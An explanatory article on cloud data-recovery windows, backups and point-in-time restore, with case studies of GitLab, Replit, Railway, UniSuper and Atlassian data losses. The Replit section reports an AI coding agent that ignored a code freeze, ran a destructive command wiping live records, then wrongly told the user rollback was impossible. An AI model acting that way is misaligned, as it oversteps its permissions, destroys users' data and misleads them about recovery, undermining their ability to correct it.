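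Customers can shorten BigQuery's time travel window to two days to save money, but they can't change the fail-safe period. Lengthening the window after deleting a table doesn't help, because the table keeps the window that applied when it was deleted. Until that window ends, the customer can take a snapshot of the table as it was before the deletion and keep it for longer.

Snowflake's default recovery window is one day. If someone drops a table at 5 p.m. on Friday, the customer has until 5 p.m. on Saturday to restore it, and probably no one will notice the loss before then. Customers on the Enterprise edition or higher can extend the window to 90 days, but those on the Standard edition can't extend it. Within the window, `UNDROP TABLE` restores the table as it was just before the deletion.

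A Snowflake customer can recover a dropped table even after creating a new one with the same name. `UNDROP` fails while the new table has that name, so the customer renames the new table first. Azure, by contrast, can't recover a deleted storage account once a new account has taken its name.

In Snowflake, dropping a whole database can shorten the recovery window for the tables in it. A company might set 90 days on its sales table but leave the database at one day. If someone drops only the table, the company has 90 days to restore it. If someone drops the database, the table is recoverable for only one day, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. To be safe, the company needs to set the longer period on the database as well.

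After time travel ends, Snowflake keeps the data in Fail-safe for seven days. *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* says customers shouldn't treat this as a longer recovery window. Fail-safe is for extreme failures, and Snowflake offers it on a best-effort basis. Recovery can take from several hours to several days. Fail-safe also can't recover any table that contains data loaded through the older version of Snowpipe Streaming, one of Snowflake's loading services. For important tables, Snowflake recommends its separate Backups feature, which customers can restore from without opening a support case.

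Customers cannot restore a dropped table if they have set Snowflake's recovery window to zero. Data from a permanent table still goes into Fail-safe, but Snowflake deletes data from a transient table, a type meant for less important data.

### Versioning and soft delete for stored files

Cloud storage services call a stored file an object (Azure calls it a blob) and keep it in a container, which AWS and Google call a bucket.

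**Amazon S3**, AWS's file storage service, has no fixed recovery window. Customers can instead turn on versioning, which keeps the old version of a file whenever someone replaces or deletes it. Without versioning, S3 permanently deletes a file on request.

With S3 versioning on, an ordinary delete command adds a "delete marker", an empty placeholder that becomes the newest version of the file. Requests for the file then return a "404 Not Found" error, as AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains, and the file disappears from ordinary lists. S3 still keeps the older version, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*.

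The customer can restore the file as follows:

- Turn on "Show versions" in the bucket's file list and search for the file.
- Check that the newest entry is a delete marker and that an older version is still there.
- Delete the marker, which makes the older version current again.

The customer needs to delete the marker, not the version underneath. If a delete command names a particular version of a file, S3 removes that version permanently, and AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* says S3 cannot recover it.

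Old versions have no expiry date, and customers pay the normal price to store them. AWS therefore recommends a rule that deletes them automatically, for instance 30 days after a newer version or a delete marker replaces them. Such a rule in effect gives the bucket a 30-day recovery window, so a period chosen to save on storage also limits how long people have to notice a mistake.

**Google Cloud Storage.** Google turns soft delete on for new buckets unless the customer has chosen another default. It covers deleted buckets and deleted or overwritten files. Customers can set a recovery window of 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. Changing the window or turning soft delete off doesn't affect files that have already been deleted.

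If a customer restores a deleted bucket from the command line, Google brings it back without its files, and the customer must restore those separately. On the web page, the customer can restore both at once.

Soft delete doesn't help when someone deletes the whole project. This happened to Arine, and a longer soft-delete window on the bucket wouldn't have changed the outcome. For important data, Google recommends keeping a copy in a different project or restricting who can delete the project.

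Some buckets may have no protection even though soft delete is on by default. Customers pay to store soft-deleted files, and Google suggests turning the feature off for temporary files that a business could lose without harm. Doing so to save money can be reasonable if those files have their own bucket, but someone might later put something valuable in it.

**Azure Storage.** As of 2025, Azure offered separate soft-delete settings for files and for the containers that hold them, each adjustable from 1 to 365 days. Microsoft's web page for creating a storage account turned both on by default at seven days, but customers who created accounts by script had to turn them on themselves. Neither setting covers deletion of the whole storage account. In that case, the customer has only best-effort recovery for up to 14 days.

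### Backups that disappear with the original

Whether a backup survives depends largely on where the provider stores it. Cloud SQL stores standard backups in the same project as the database. A customer can keep a manual backup indefinitely after deleting the instance, but deleting the project deletes the backup too. Google also sells "enhanced" backups, which it stores in a separate, centrally managed project. RDS can copy automatic backups to another AWS region, and it keeps those copies even if the customer deletes the local ones.

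Azure's long-term backups survive the deletion of a server because they are separate from it. Once a customer turns them on, Azure copies a full backup to different storage every week and can keep it for up to ten years. These copies don't include the log of later changes, so a shop that has only long-term backups left could lose almost a week of orders, or more if it keeps only a monthly copy.

Customers can't download Azure SQL's automatic backups. To keep a copy outside Azure, they have to export the database to a file and store it themselves. They can only do this export while the database still exists.

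Customers usually can't recover a backup they delete directly. Google warns that this is true of retained Cloud SQL backups. But in 2025 some services gave backups their own recovery window. Azure Backup, which covers virtual machines among other things, kept deleted backups for 14 more days by default. AWS's Recycle Bin could hold deleted disk snapshots for up to a year, but only if the customer had set a rule for this before deleting them.

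### Keys and secrets

Losing one encryption key can make more data unreadable than deleting a database would. Cloud services commonly encrypt each file, disk or backup with its own data key, then encrypt that data key with a main key that the customer controls. A single main key can protect thousands of items, and nobody can decrypt them without it.

Cloud providers wait for different periods before destroying an encryption key. In 2025, AWS KMS customers had to schedule a key's deletion, and AWS then waited 30 days unless they chose a shorter period of at least seven. Google Cloud KMS also waited 30 days by default. In both services, the key stopped working as soon as the wait began. Customers could cancel the deletion before the wait ended, but they had to re-enable the key before anything could use it. Azure Key Vault instead used soft delete, which customers couldn't turn off, and kept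 deleted keys for 90 days by default.

Disabling the key right away warns the customer, because working systems that need it will soon start to fail. There is no such warning if the key protects only old backups, since nobody may try to open them for a year, after the 30-day window has closed. An RDS final snapshot never expires, but it can't be restored once AWS has destroyed its key.

A backup is also unusable while its key exists but can't be accessed. Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* says that Cloud SQL needs access to a customer's key to restore a backup encrypted with it. The key belongs to a particular region, so if that region goes down, the customer can't restore the backup in another one, even if the backup is undamaged.

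Secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, had similar windows in 2025. AWS Secrets Manager waited 30 days by default before permanently deleting a secret, and Azure Key Vault waited 90 days, as it did for keys. Google's Secret Manager destroyed a secret's value immediately unless the customer had set a delay. Losing a secret is usually less serious than losing a key, because an administrator can issue a new password and update the programs that used the old one.

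## What if the data is deleted inside a database that still exists?

In the earlier example, a shop's employee removed the orders table with `DROP TABLE orders`. This didn't start the server's recovery window, because the provider never received a deletion request. The command went to the database software, over the same kind of connection that the shop's website uses to record sales.

A longer recovery window wouldn't help. If the shop deleted the whole server and then restored it, the server would come back as it was when it was deleted, without the orders.

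Providers can't easily spot this kind of mistake either, because programs delete data all day. A shop's website clears abandoned baskets, and developers drop old tables when they release a new version. A `DELETE` command normally includes a condition that limits it to certain rows. If someone forgets the condition, the command is still valid and empties the whole table.

Snowflake and BigQuery can restore a single dropped table, but PostgreSQL, a free database program that many cloud companies rent out, has no command for undoing a drop once it has taken effect. GitLab and the Replit and Railway customers described below were all using PostgreSQL. To recover, they needed a copy of the data from before the deletion, and preferably a record of all changes made since the copy.

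### How point-in-time restore works

PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log. According to Crunchy Data's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, the log exists mainly for crash recovery. After a power cut, for example, the database replays the latest entries to return to a consistent state. Point-in-time restore uses the same log.

Restoring the database to a chosen moment requires a base copy of its files made before the mistake and every log entry from when the copy was made until that moment. PostgreSQL removes old log files once it no longer needs them, so someone has to set up the server to save them elsewhere first, which is called archiving the log. Managed database services usually do this for the customer.

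Suppose the shop's provider makes a full copy of the database at 02:00 every night. At 14:07:30 an employee drops the orders table, thinking that it belongs to a test database. A colleague notices at 14:40. The shop can then recover as follows:

1. It stops the website from accepting changes, because a restore may discard anything customers do from now on.
2. It restores the 02:00 copy to a new server.
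3. The database software replays the log from 02:00, repeating every sale and every change of address in order, and stops at 14:07:29.
4. The shop checks that the orders are there and connects the website to the new server.

The result depends on the moment the shop chooses.

| Restore to | The orders table | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Returns without the last seven and a half minutes of orders | Every change in the database after 14:00 |
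| 14:07:29 | Returns with almost every order | Changes to other tables between 14:07:29 and 14:40 |
| 14:08:00 | Still missing, because the replay repeats the `DROP` command | Changes to other tables between 14:08 and 14:40 |

In PostgreSQL, the administrator writes the chosen time, called the recovery target, into a configuration file. interdb.jp's *How Point-in-Time Recovery Works* gives an example with the target set to 12:05, the time of the error. If the administrator sets no target, PostgreSQL replays the log to the end. pgEdge's *Point-in-Time Recovery* explains that this is usually best after a hardware failure, but here it would delete the orders again. The target can be a transaction instead of a time, which helps if customers placed orders in the same second as the mistake.

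The shop could avoid most of the loss in the other tables by keeping the old server and copying only the orders table back from the new one. But the tables may then be inconsistent. If a customer received a refund at 14:20, the payments table would show it, but the restored order would still be marked as paid.

On Amazon RDS, the customer may have to wait a few minutes before restoring. RDS saves its logs to separate storage every five minutes, and AWS shows customers the latest time they can restore to. Someone who notices the missing table at 14:08 might find that this time is still 14:05. The restore itself can also be slow. RDS starts from the snapshot closest to the chosen time and then applies the logs, so a busy database takes longer, as AWS's *Why does the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance take* explains. The usual method creates a new database server, and AWS notes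 that the customer has to pay for that server too and do some of the work by hand.

Point-in-time restore has a time limit of its own, because the provider keeps the copies and logs only for a set period. With seven days of history, the shop can undo a deletion from earlier in the week but not one from two weeks ago. The shop also needs to know roughly when the deletion happened. This is easy for a dropped table, since the website breaks. Recovery is much harder if a faulty program has been deleting a few rows a day, because restoring the database to a point before the first deletion would also discard days of good data.

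### GitLab's lost evening

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. In January 2017, the site's database ran on two PostgreSQL servers that GitLab managed itself. The primary server did all the work, and the secondary held a live copy in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company lost about six hours of data from both.

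At about 17:20 UTC on 31 January, an engineer was preparing to test a way of spreading the database's load across several servers. The test would run in GitLab's staging environment, a private copy of the site for trying out changes. Staging automatically received a snapshot of the live database at 01:00 each day, but the engineer wanted newer data for the test and took another snapshot by hand, which was not intended as a backup.

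From about 19:00, the load on the live database rose until many users couldn't post comments. GitLab suspected spammers. It later found that part of the load came from a background job that was trying to delete an employee's account, though the postmortem doesn't estimate how much. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab's system for handling such reports made it easy to overlook whose account it was. Someone accidentally scheduled the account and all its data for permanent deletion, which GitLab calls a "hard delete". A soft delete would probably have caused much less load, because hiding an account takes far fewer changes than removing everything the person wrote. GitLab afterwards opened a task to stop hard-deleting users reported as spammers.

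By about 23:00, the secondary server had fallen so far behind that it needed log files the primary had already removed. GitLab wasn't archiving its log, so the secondary couldn't catch up. The engineers had to empty the secondary and copy the whole database from the primary again.

GitLab's engineers emptied the secondary and started the copying tool, which hung without a useful message. They raised the limit on replication connections, but then the primary wouldn't restart until they had also lowered another setting. The tool still seemed to hang because it was waiting for the primary to start sending data. This wait is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's documentation made that clear, and an engineer who did know wasn't working that night. According to GitLab's first report of the incident (2017), the engineer doing the repair had meant to stop for the night at about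 23:00 his time.

At about 23:30, he guessed that the failed attempts had left files behind on the secondary and tried to delete its database directory, but he was logged in to the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already removed around 300 GB, leaving only about 4.5 GB.

No provider's recovery window could have helped, because he had deleted files on a server that was still running. The engineers turned to their own recovery procedures, and the postmortem lists four of them.

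| Procedure | Its state that night |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon S3 | Failing without anyone knowing; the bucket was empty |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | Working, but the automatic one was more than 22 hours old |
| Azure snapshots of whole disks | On for the servers that held code, never turned on for the database servers |
| Replication to the secondary server | Broken, and the engineers had just emptied the secondary |

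The daily export failed because the live database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, while the export tool ran on a different server, where GitLab's software defaulted to version 9.2. The older tool stopped with an error each time. The system emailed a warning about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked proper authentication. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody tried to restore one, which would have revealed that there were none.

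Of the four procedures covered in GitLab's postmortem, only one was a database backup that the company had set up, relied on and lost without noticing. GitLab had decided that it didn't need the Azure snapshots for its database, partly because restoring one could take days. Replication isn't a backup, and the staging snapshots worked as intended. GitLab used one of them to restore the site. People often retell this incident as the failure of five backups because GitLab concluded in its first report that each of five "backup/replication techniques" either didn't work reliably or had never been set up. That report was written while engineers were still copying data, and the postmortem, published nine days later, is the better source.

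GitLab had one proper backup of its database and never checked it, so the phrase "five failed backups" is misleading in making the loss sound like extraordinary bad luck. The retelling also leaves out log archiving, the procedure that would have helped most. With an archived log, GitLab could probably have replayed the evening's changes on top of an earlier copy and lost almost nothing. The secondary could also have used the archive to catch up, so nobody would have needed to delete a directory that night. GitLab's list of improvements included looking into point-in-time recovery.

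The engineers restored the database from the 17:20 snapshot, which existed only because of a planned load test. Otherwise they would have had to use the one from 01:00 and would have lost about 16 more hours of data. The staging servers were in another region and had cheap, slow disks, and copying the data back took around 18 hours.

The copy was still missing its webhooks, which are automatic messages to other companies' programs. GitLab removes these when it loads a snapshot into staging, to keep tests from triggering them by accident. The engineers had to recover them separately from the original snapshot. They also moved every numbering sequence in the database forward by 100,000 so that a new comment or project wouldn't get a number that had belonged to a lost one. GitLab finished the restoration at about 18:00 on 1 February.

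GitLab lost the database changes made between 17:20 and about 23:30. It estimated that this affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but said exact figures were hard to establish. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately. The company used it to recreate projects started that evening, but only in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests (proposals to change the code).

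GitLab began taking the snapshots hourly instead of daily. It also planned automated tests of its backups and decided to make someone responsible for protecting the data.

### The Replit agent that said rollback was impossible

Replit runs a service where customers describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app this way. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies from the app's database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent in writing to make no more changes without permission.

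The agent did this with an ordinary developer's command. Tianzhou's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (2026) identifies it as `npm run db:push`, run at 4:26 a.m. after some queries had returned no results. Commands of this type change a live database to match the table definitions in an app's code, as Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains for its own version. Tianzhou describes `db:push` as a wrapper around the commands that drop and create tables. His company, Bytebase, sells software for blocking such commands, but Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* also blames a "database push".

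The database still existed, so recovering the records required an older version of its contents. Lemkin, Amjad Masad (Replit's chief executive) and the agent gave different accounts of whether one existed.

| | What happened | Could the data come back? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in chat messages that Lemkin posted | It had run commands without permission and destroyed all the live data | No: rollback didn't cover databases, and it had destroyed every version |
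| Lemkin | The agent had ignored the freeze and deleted the database | Yes: he tried the rollback and it worked |
| Masad | The agent had deleted live data, which should never be possible | Yes: Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click |

Lemkin's correction is the best evidence that the data returned. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted by ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*. Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means only that he started the rollback himself after the agent had told him not to bother.

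Replit's documentation supports Lemkin. The Stack found that the beginner's guide already described rollback as returning an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoing any database changes made since. Two months before the incident, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained how this worked, in an account written for Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Neon kept a history of every change to a customer's data, typically for up to seven days. When a customer picked a checkpoint, Neon created a "branch", a version of the database as it stood at that checkpoint. This was almost instant because a branch shares unchanged data with the live database instead of copying it. The customer could try out the old version, and if they wanted to restore it, Replit replaced the live database with the branch.

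A form of point-in-time restore, drawing on Neon's history of changes, therefore very likely recovered Lemkin's data. Neither he nor Masad described the technical steps, so this conclusion depends on how well Lemkin's word "rollback" matches the documentation. Masad's mention of backups is consistent with it, since he was describing the same one-click feature. The recovery was not mainly luck, because Replit had built the feature for mistakes like this one. However, rolling back also discards any code written since the checkpoint.

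The agent's false answer that the data couldn't be recovered could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it for a week, Neon's history might have expired, making recovery impossible. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents. That is plausible, and Replit said it was fixing the problem.

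The agent's account of its motives deserves less trust. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*, and many reports repeated this as the cause. But a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate, and this one had just been wrong about rollback. A log of the commands the database ran would be much better evidence. Some of the press also repeated its claim about rollback as fact. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback feature that could recover the project, and Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the deletion.

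The stakes were lower than the headlines suggested, since the app wasn't yet in commercial use, as Tianzhou notes. The Stack doubted that a quickly built personal project should be called "production". Still, Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on it, and a customer with a real business could easily have believed the same answer.

### What Replit customers can restore now

Lemkin's app used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem, because it let an agent working on the code reach the live records. The shared database probably also made recovery simpler, because rolling back the development environment restored the live records too. Within days of the incident, Replit started giving each app separate databases for development and production.

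Rolling back to a checkpoint therefore no longer affects live data. A customer who tried Lemkin's fix today would get old code and old test data, but the live records would still be missing. They would need point-in-time restore or a daily backup of the production database to recover those records.

Replit's *Data recovery* says that point-in-time restore is on by default for production databases, with seven days of history. Customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend this to 28 days if they pay for the extra storage. Any customer can shorten the period to as little as six hours or turn the feature off.

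The July 2026 version of Replit's *Data recovery* listed a 28-day recovery window for Pro and Teams without mentioning that users had to select it. A Pro customer who remembers that figure should check the setting, because a new database starts with a seven-day window.

Restoring replaces the live data immediately. The customer can then restore to an earlier moment but not a later one, so starting too early permanently loses the good data written between the restore point and the mistake. If they aren't sure when the mistake happened, they should start with the latest likely time and try earlier ones if the records are still missing.

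Customers on paid plans can also schedule a daily backup and keep each one for 7 days, or for up to 28 on the plans above Core. Each backup is a complete copy that doesn't depend on the point-in-time history. Restoring one doesn't erase the data it replaces, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to recover that data. Replit archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips its backups while it is archived.

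### The dropped schema on Railway

One morning in early May 2026, docrocket-mad, the Railway customer with the children's science business, lost the main schema (group of tables) of a PostgreSQL database to a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command. It held the company's bookings, customer details and financial records. The dashboard showed no backups, so within about 20 minutes of the deletion the customer asked on Railway's forum whether Railway had anything else, such as archived logs or internal snapshots.

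The first answer was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. The customer pointed out that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data a few days earlier. The reply marked as the solution was that the cases were very different. Railway keeps a snapshot so that customers such as PocketOS can reverse the deletion of a whole volume, but this customer's volume was intact, so that protection didn't apply. The thread doesn't show whether the person who wrote this reply works for Railway.

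The reply correctly explains why no recovery window had started, but it doesn't quite answer the customer's question. Any copy of the volume made before 8:45 that morning would have contained the tables, whichever command later removed them. Such a copy may have existed if Railway regularly makes disaster backups of every volume, as the customer understood from its blog, but not if it takes a snapshot only when someone deletes a volume. Nobody in the thread said which was true, and the customer accepted the explanation and closed the request.

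By then the customer had saved the database's remaining files before restarting anything, and was trying to reconstruct the records from the write-ahead log. This was sensible but unlikely to succeed, because a server normally keeps only its recent log files. Without an earlier copy of the database to start from, those may cover only a small part of the data. The customer didn't report whether it worked.

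The customer suggested that Railway's PostgreSQL databases come with a safeguard against destructive commands or an automatic daily export to separate storage. Either would have helped here. They also asked Railway to warn people that its backup feature doesn't protect against dropped tables. That isn't quite right. This customer had never turned backups on, but a backup from the previous night would have restored everything except that morning's bookings.

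## Why did deletions by providers' own tools and scripts bypass the window?

Providers also delete customers' data by mistake. In 2022, a script at Atlassian, which sells software for planning and documenting work, removed the sites of 775 customers in under half an hour. In 2024, a Google system deleted hundreds of virtual machines belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Neither UniSuper nor Atlassian's customers had requested the deletions, whereas the PocketOS loss began with a delete command sent through the customer's own account. They had no recovery window, and rebuilding their systems from backups took up to two weeks.

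### UniSuper's private cloud expires

In March 2024, the fund UniSuper was investing over $135 billion for more than 647,000 members (UniSuper, 2024). It had replaced two data centres in Melbourne with Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs VMware's software for virtual machines on Google's hardware. Many companies run the same software in their own buildings. Customers rent the Google service in units called private clouds, each with its own servers, storage, network and management software.

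Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that in early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, which had particular requirements about where its capacity should be. They left one field blank, and the system filled in a fixed term of one year, which nobody at Google knew it would do. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

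UniSuper got no warning. Google explains that it notifies customers before deletions they request, and UniSuper hadn't requested one. Warnings would be more useful for deletions like UniSuper's, because customers who request a deletion already know about it.

Google had replaced the internal tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion. The change prevented staff from repeating the mistake, but the private cloud they had already set up still had its end date. Google cleaned up its database and manually reviewed every VMware Engine private cloud to see whether others were at risk only after UniSuper's outage.

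This service already deleted some private clouds automatically. Google Cloud's *VMware Engine release notes* show that from November 2021 the service deleted any single-server private cloud after 60 days, because Google meant these for testing. Customers could read about that limit beforehand. Google hasn't said whether the same mechanism deleted UniSuper's private cloud, but there is no obvious reason why a system that routinely deletes expired private clouds would flag one more as an error.

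### What Google deleted and what survived

Google published its account on 24 May. Until then, the main source was the two chief executives' joint statement of 8 May, which gave a different impression of the scale.

| | Joint statement | Google's later account |
|---|---|---|
| What Google deleted | UniSuper's "Private Cloud subscription" | One of UniSuper's several VMware Engine private clouds |
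| Where it was | "Two geographies" | Two zones of one region |
| Cause | A misconfiguration during setup | A blank field that became a one-year term |
| Backups that helped | Those held with another service provider | Those in Google Cloud Storage in the same region, and third-party backup software |

UniSuper's Google account, its projects and its other private clouds survived. Google's 30-day window for restoring a project didn't apply because nobody had deleted a project. Many readers wrongly took "subscription" to mean UniSuper's entire Google account, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reported that Google had deleted all the data associated with it, including a copy in a second region.

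Compton (2024), in *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, came closer by comparing the statement with Google's documentation. He pointed out that Google Cloud has regions and zones, but nothing called a "geography". A region is an area such as Sydney, and its zones are separate sites, so a fault in one needn't stop the others. VMware Engine offers a "stretched" private cloud, which runs across two zones in one region. Compton thought UniSuper probably used one, and Google's later account fitted his guess.

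The release notes also fit this explanation. Stretched private clouds became available in Sydney in January 2023, around the time Google set up this private cloud. The notes don't list Melbourne, Google's other Australian region, as a VMware Engine location until June 2025. So the "two geographies" were very likely two parts of Sydney. A stretched private cloud is a single resource, so deleting it removes both halves.

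Compton wrongly suspected that someone at UniSuper had approved a faulty automated change, and corrected this at the top of his post once the details came out. The statement's vague wording made it easy to misread. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that the wording also worried Google's other customers, who spent the week asking for assurances about their own systems.

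### What brought UniSuper back

UniSuper restored its systems from backups. Google credits the ones in Google Cloud Storage, which the deletion didn't touch, along with third-party backup software. The joint statement credits backups with "an additional service provider". The backups made with that software may not be the ones held by the additional provider, because a company can use another firm's software to store backups with Google. But UniSuper's chief executive had told members on 6 May that using other cloud providers had made the restoration possible. UniSuper most likely drew on copies both inside and outside Google.

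UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage survived because Google had deleted one private cloud and left the rest of the account alone. The Pragmatic Engineer's conclusion that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without its outside backup is therefore too strong. Neither company has said how complete the Google copies were or how much of the data came from each place, so nobody outside can tell whether UniSuper could have managed with Google's copies alone. Keeping a copy elsewhere was still sensible, because UniSuper could not have counted on the deletion sparing the rest of its account.

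Even with the data available, teams from both companies had to work around the clock for several days to recreate the private cloud, restore its network and security settings, reinstall the applications and load the data. According to UniSuper's outage updates (2024), members could log in again from midday on 9 May and use the mobile app by 13 May, and the last retirement calculators returned on 15 May. Pension payments and investment trading continued throughout the outage.

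Reports differ on when the outage started. The Pragmatic Engineer gives 29 April. The Stack's *Google praises UniSuper's CIO after GCP error* dates the deletion to 2 May, the day of UniSuper's first public notice. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after 'unprecedented' outage* says members lost access on the evening of 1 May. This is probably the best estimate, and it agrees with iTnews, which counted nine days without online services. The 29 April date probably comes from a misunderstanding of what UniSuper told members on 6 May, which was that the first balances they would see again would be those of 29 April. Neither UniSuper nor Google has published the hour of the deletion.

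By 9 May, UniSuper members could see balances for that day, though without some pending transactions, so the earlier balances don't mean that UniSuper lost everything after 29 April. The joint statement says only that the backups "minimised data loss", which doesn't rule out some loss, and neither company has given a figure for any.

### Did VMware Engine have a recovery window?

Google gave customers a very short recovery window when they asked to delete a private cloud. Under Google's API rules as of May 2024, which Compton quoted, a delete request marked the private cloud as deleted and gave it an expiry time, and the customer could restore it until then. The documentation for a Google Cloud programming library puts the default delay at three hours. Customers could also set the delay to zero, which began the deletion immediately. A reader pointed out to Compton that Terraform always set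 it to zero.

Google hasn't said whether this delay applied when UniSuper's one-year term expired. If it did, someone would have had to notice within about three hours, without any message from Google, that the private cloud was due for deletion. Otherwise, there was no recovery window. Customers set the length of the delay in a delete request, and nobody had sent a delete request in this case.

Google has since changed the service twice. From 24 May 2024, the day it published its account of the incident, the deletion of a private cloud could take up to 24 hours, and a customer could ask support to stop it. This would have been a weak protection for UniSuper, because the virtual machines keep running during those hours and a customer who didn't know about the deletion would have little reason to contact support.

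The second change, in February 2025, was a proper soft delete lasting seven days. Google Cloud's *Delete a private cloud* explains that Google keeps the data and settings during that time but immediately cuts the virtual machines' network connections and blocks access to the private cloud. This is better because the customer can notice the outage while everything can still be restored. UniSuper's members couldn't log in, and the fund had posted a notice by 2 May. With seven days to react, it would almost certainly have got its private cloud back by cancelling the deletion, if the window also covered private clouds that expired.

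Google's customer instructions don't make that last point clear. They describe what happens after someone sends a delete command, and the customer still chooses a delay of up to eight hours before the process starts. In May 2024, Google said it had corrected the behaviour that scheduled private clouds like UniSuper's for deletion. It also moved this kind of setup into the ordinary customer interface. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, customers who configure a private cloud there would get a warning before any deletion.

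In the same account, Google Cloud assured customers that it had strong safeguards, including soft delete and advance notice, "as appropriate", and that it had confirmed they were still in place. This was misleading for VMware Engine, the service that had just failed, because it didn't get its seven-day soft delete until nearly nine months later.

### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes

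Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they write and store documents. A site consists of a customer's products, user accounts and settings. According to its incident review, Atlassian meant to remove one old app from several hundred sites but deleted the sites instead (Atlassian, 2022).

Atlassian had acquired the app, Insight, and built its features into Jira Service Management, so the separate version was no longer needed. One team asked another to delete that version from the sites that still had it, using an existing script. The requesting team should have supplied the identifier of each copy of the app, but most of the identifiers it supplied were for whole sites.

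The script passed these identifiers to an API that deleted whatever each one referred to, whether an app or a site. The API gave no warning that deleting a site was a much bigger request.

Before the full run, Atlassian had other engineers review the script. They checked which API command it used and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. Atlassian also ran it in a staging environment, where the error couldn't show up because the customers' identifiers didn't exist there. It then ran the script on 30 real sites. That trial succeeded because someone had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding, and they were correct. A trial on 30 entries from the rest of the list would have exposed the problem with a small fraction of the damage.

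The full run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April 2022 and ended at 08:01. The script deleted 883 sites in list order, about one every second and a half. The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script ran at a steady pace, roughly 575 sites were still intact then.

Nobody stopped the script, and Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions had gone through a standard process and so looked normal. The company opened a major incident at 08:17 and connected the complaint to the script at 08:53, 75 minutes after the first deletion. Even a one-day recovery window on the sites would have given Atlassian plenty of time to reverse the deletions.

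### Why restoring the sites took until 18 April

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days, tested them and could restore any one of its databases to a chosen moment. It regularly used them to help individual customers who had deleted their own data. But the first customers didn't get their sites back until 8 April, and the last waited until 18 April.

One obstacle to recovery was that each Atlassian database holds many customers' data. Restoring a whole database to its state on the morning of 5 April would also have erased its other customers' later work, and more than 99% of Atlassian's users were still working normally. Its engineers had to extract each deleted customer's records from a backup and put them back into the live database.

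The other obstacle was that each site's user accounts, permissions, attachments, settings and product data are spread over many separate services. Atlassian had instructions for restoring one site across all of them, but no way to do this for hundreds at once. It used two methods to restore the sites.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the restored site | New | The original one |
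| Work involved | About 70 steps, mostly one after another | Just over 30 steps, many at the same time |
| Time needed | About 48 hours per batch of sites | About 12 hours per site |
| When Atlassian used it | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| What it restored | 112 sites, with 53% of affected users | 771 sites, with 47% of affected users |

In the first method, Atlassian created an empty site and filled it from the backups. The new site had a new identifier, so engineers had to find and replace the old identifier in huge numbers of records, including those of apps made by other companies, and coordinate with each app's maker. At that rate, restoring everyone would have taken three weeks.

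On 9 April, they proposed recreating the deleted records under their original identifiers. This removed over half the steps, but they had to test the new method and adapt their existing automation to it. Soft delete avoids most of this work because the records stay in place, and everything that refers to them still works when they become visible again.

For most customers, Atlassian restored the main databases to a point five minutes before the deletion, and it says no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But 57 of the first customers restored got some Confluence or Insight databases from an older point, because staff had retrieved the backups by hand and without a consistent rule. Atlassian found this in a later audit and recovered the missing data, but it was still helping those customers put it back when it published the review. The company met its target of losing no more than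 an hour of data but missed its target for restoring service quickly enough.

### Why customers couldn't reach support

Atlassian's form for reporting urgent technical problems required customers to log in and enter the address of a working site. The script had deleted the addresses, so most of the customers who needed the form couldn't use it.

Atlassian also had trouble reaching the affected customers, because the names and contact details of each site's administrators had been deleted with the site. The company wrote to the billing and technical contacts it had on file, but many were out of date. Staff then spent days piecing together a new list from billing systems, old support requests and other backups. Support requests that did get through often went to the wrong queue because Atlassian's systems sorted them by the deleted identifiers.

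Atlassian could have told everyone publicly at once. It updated its status page on the first morning but didn't post a broad message on Twitter until 7 April, about 41 hours after the deletions began. It published its first detailed explanation on 12 April. The company admitted that it should have spoken sooner, even without knowing when it would restore the sites.

### What became of "universal soft deletes"

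Atlassian's first promise in the review was to "globally prevent" the deletion of any customer data that hadn't been soft-deleted first. Staff would have to test that they could reverse a deletion before running it on live data, and they would try it on Atlassian's own sites before customers' sites. In the meantime, the company blocked bulk deletion of sites.

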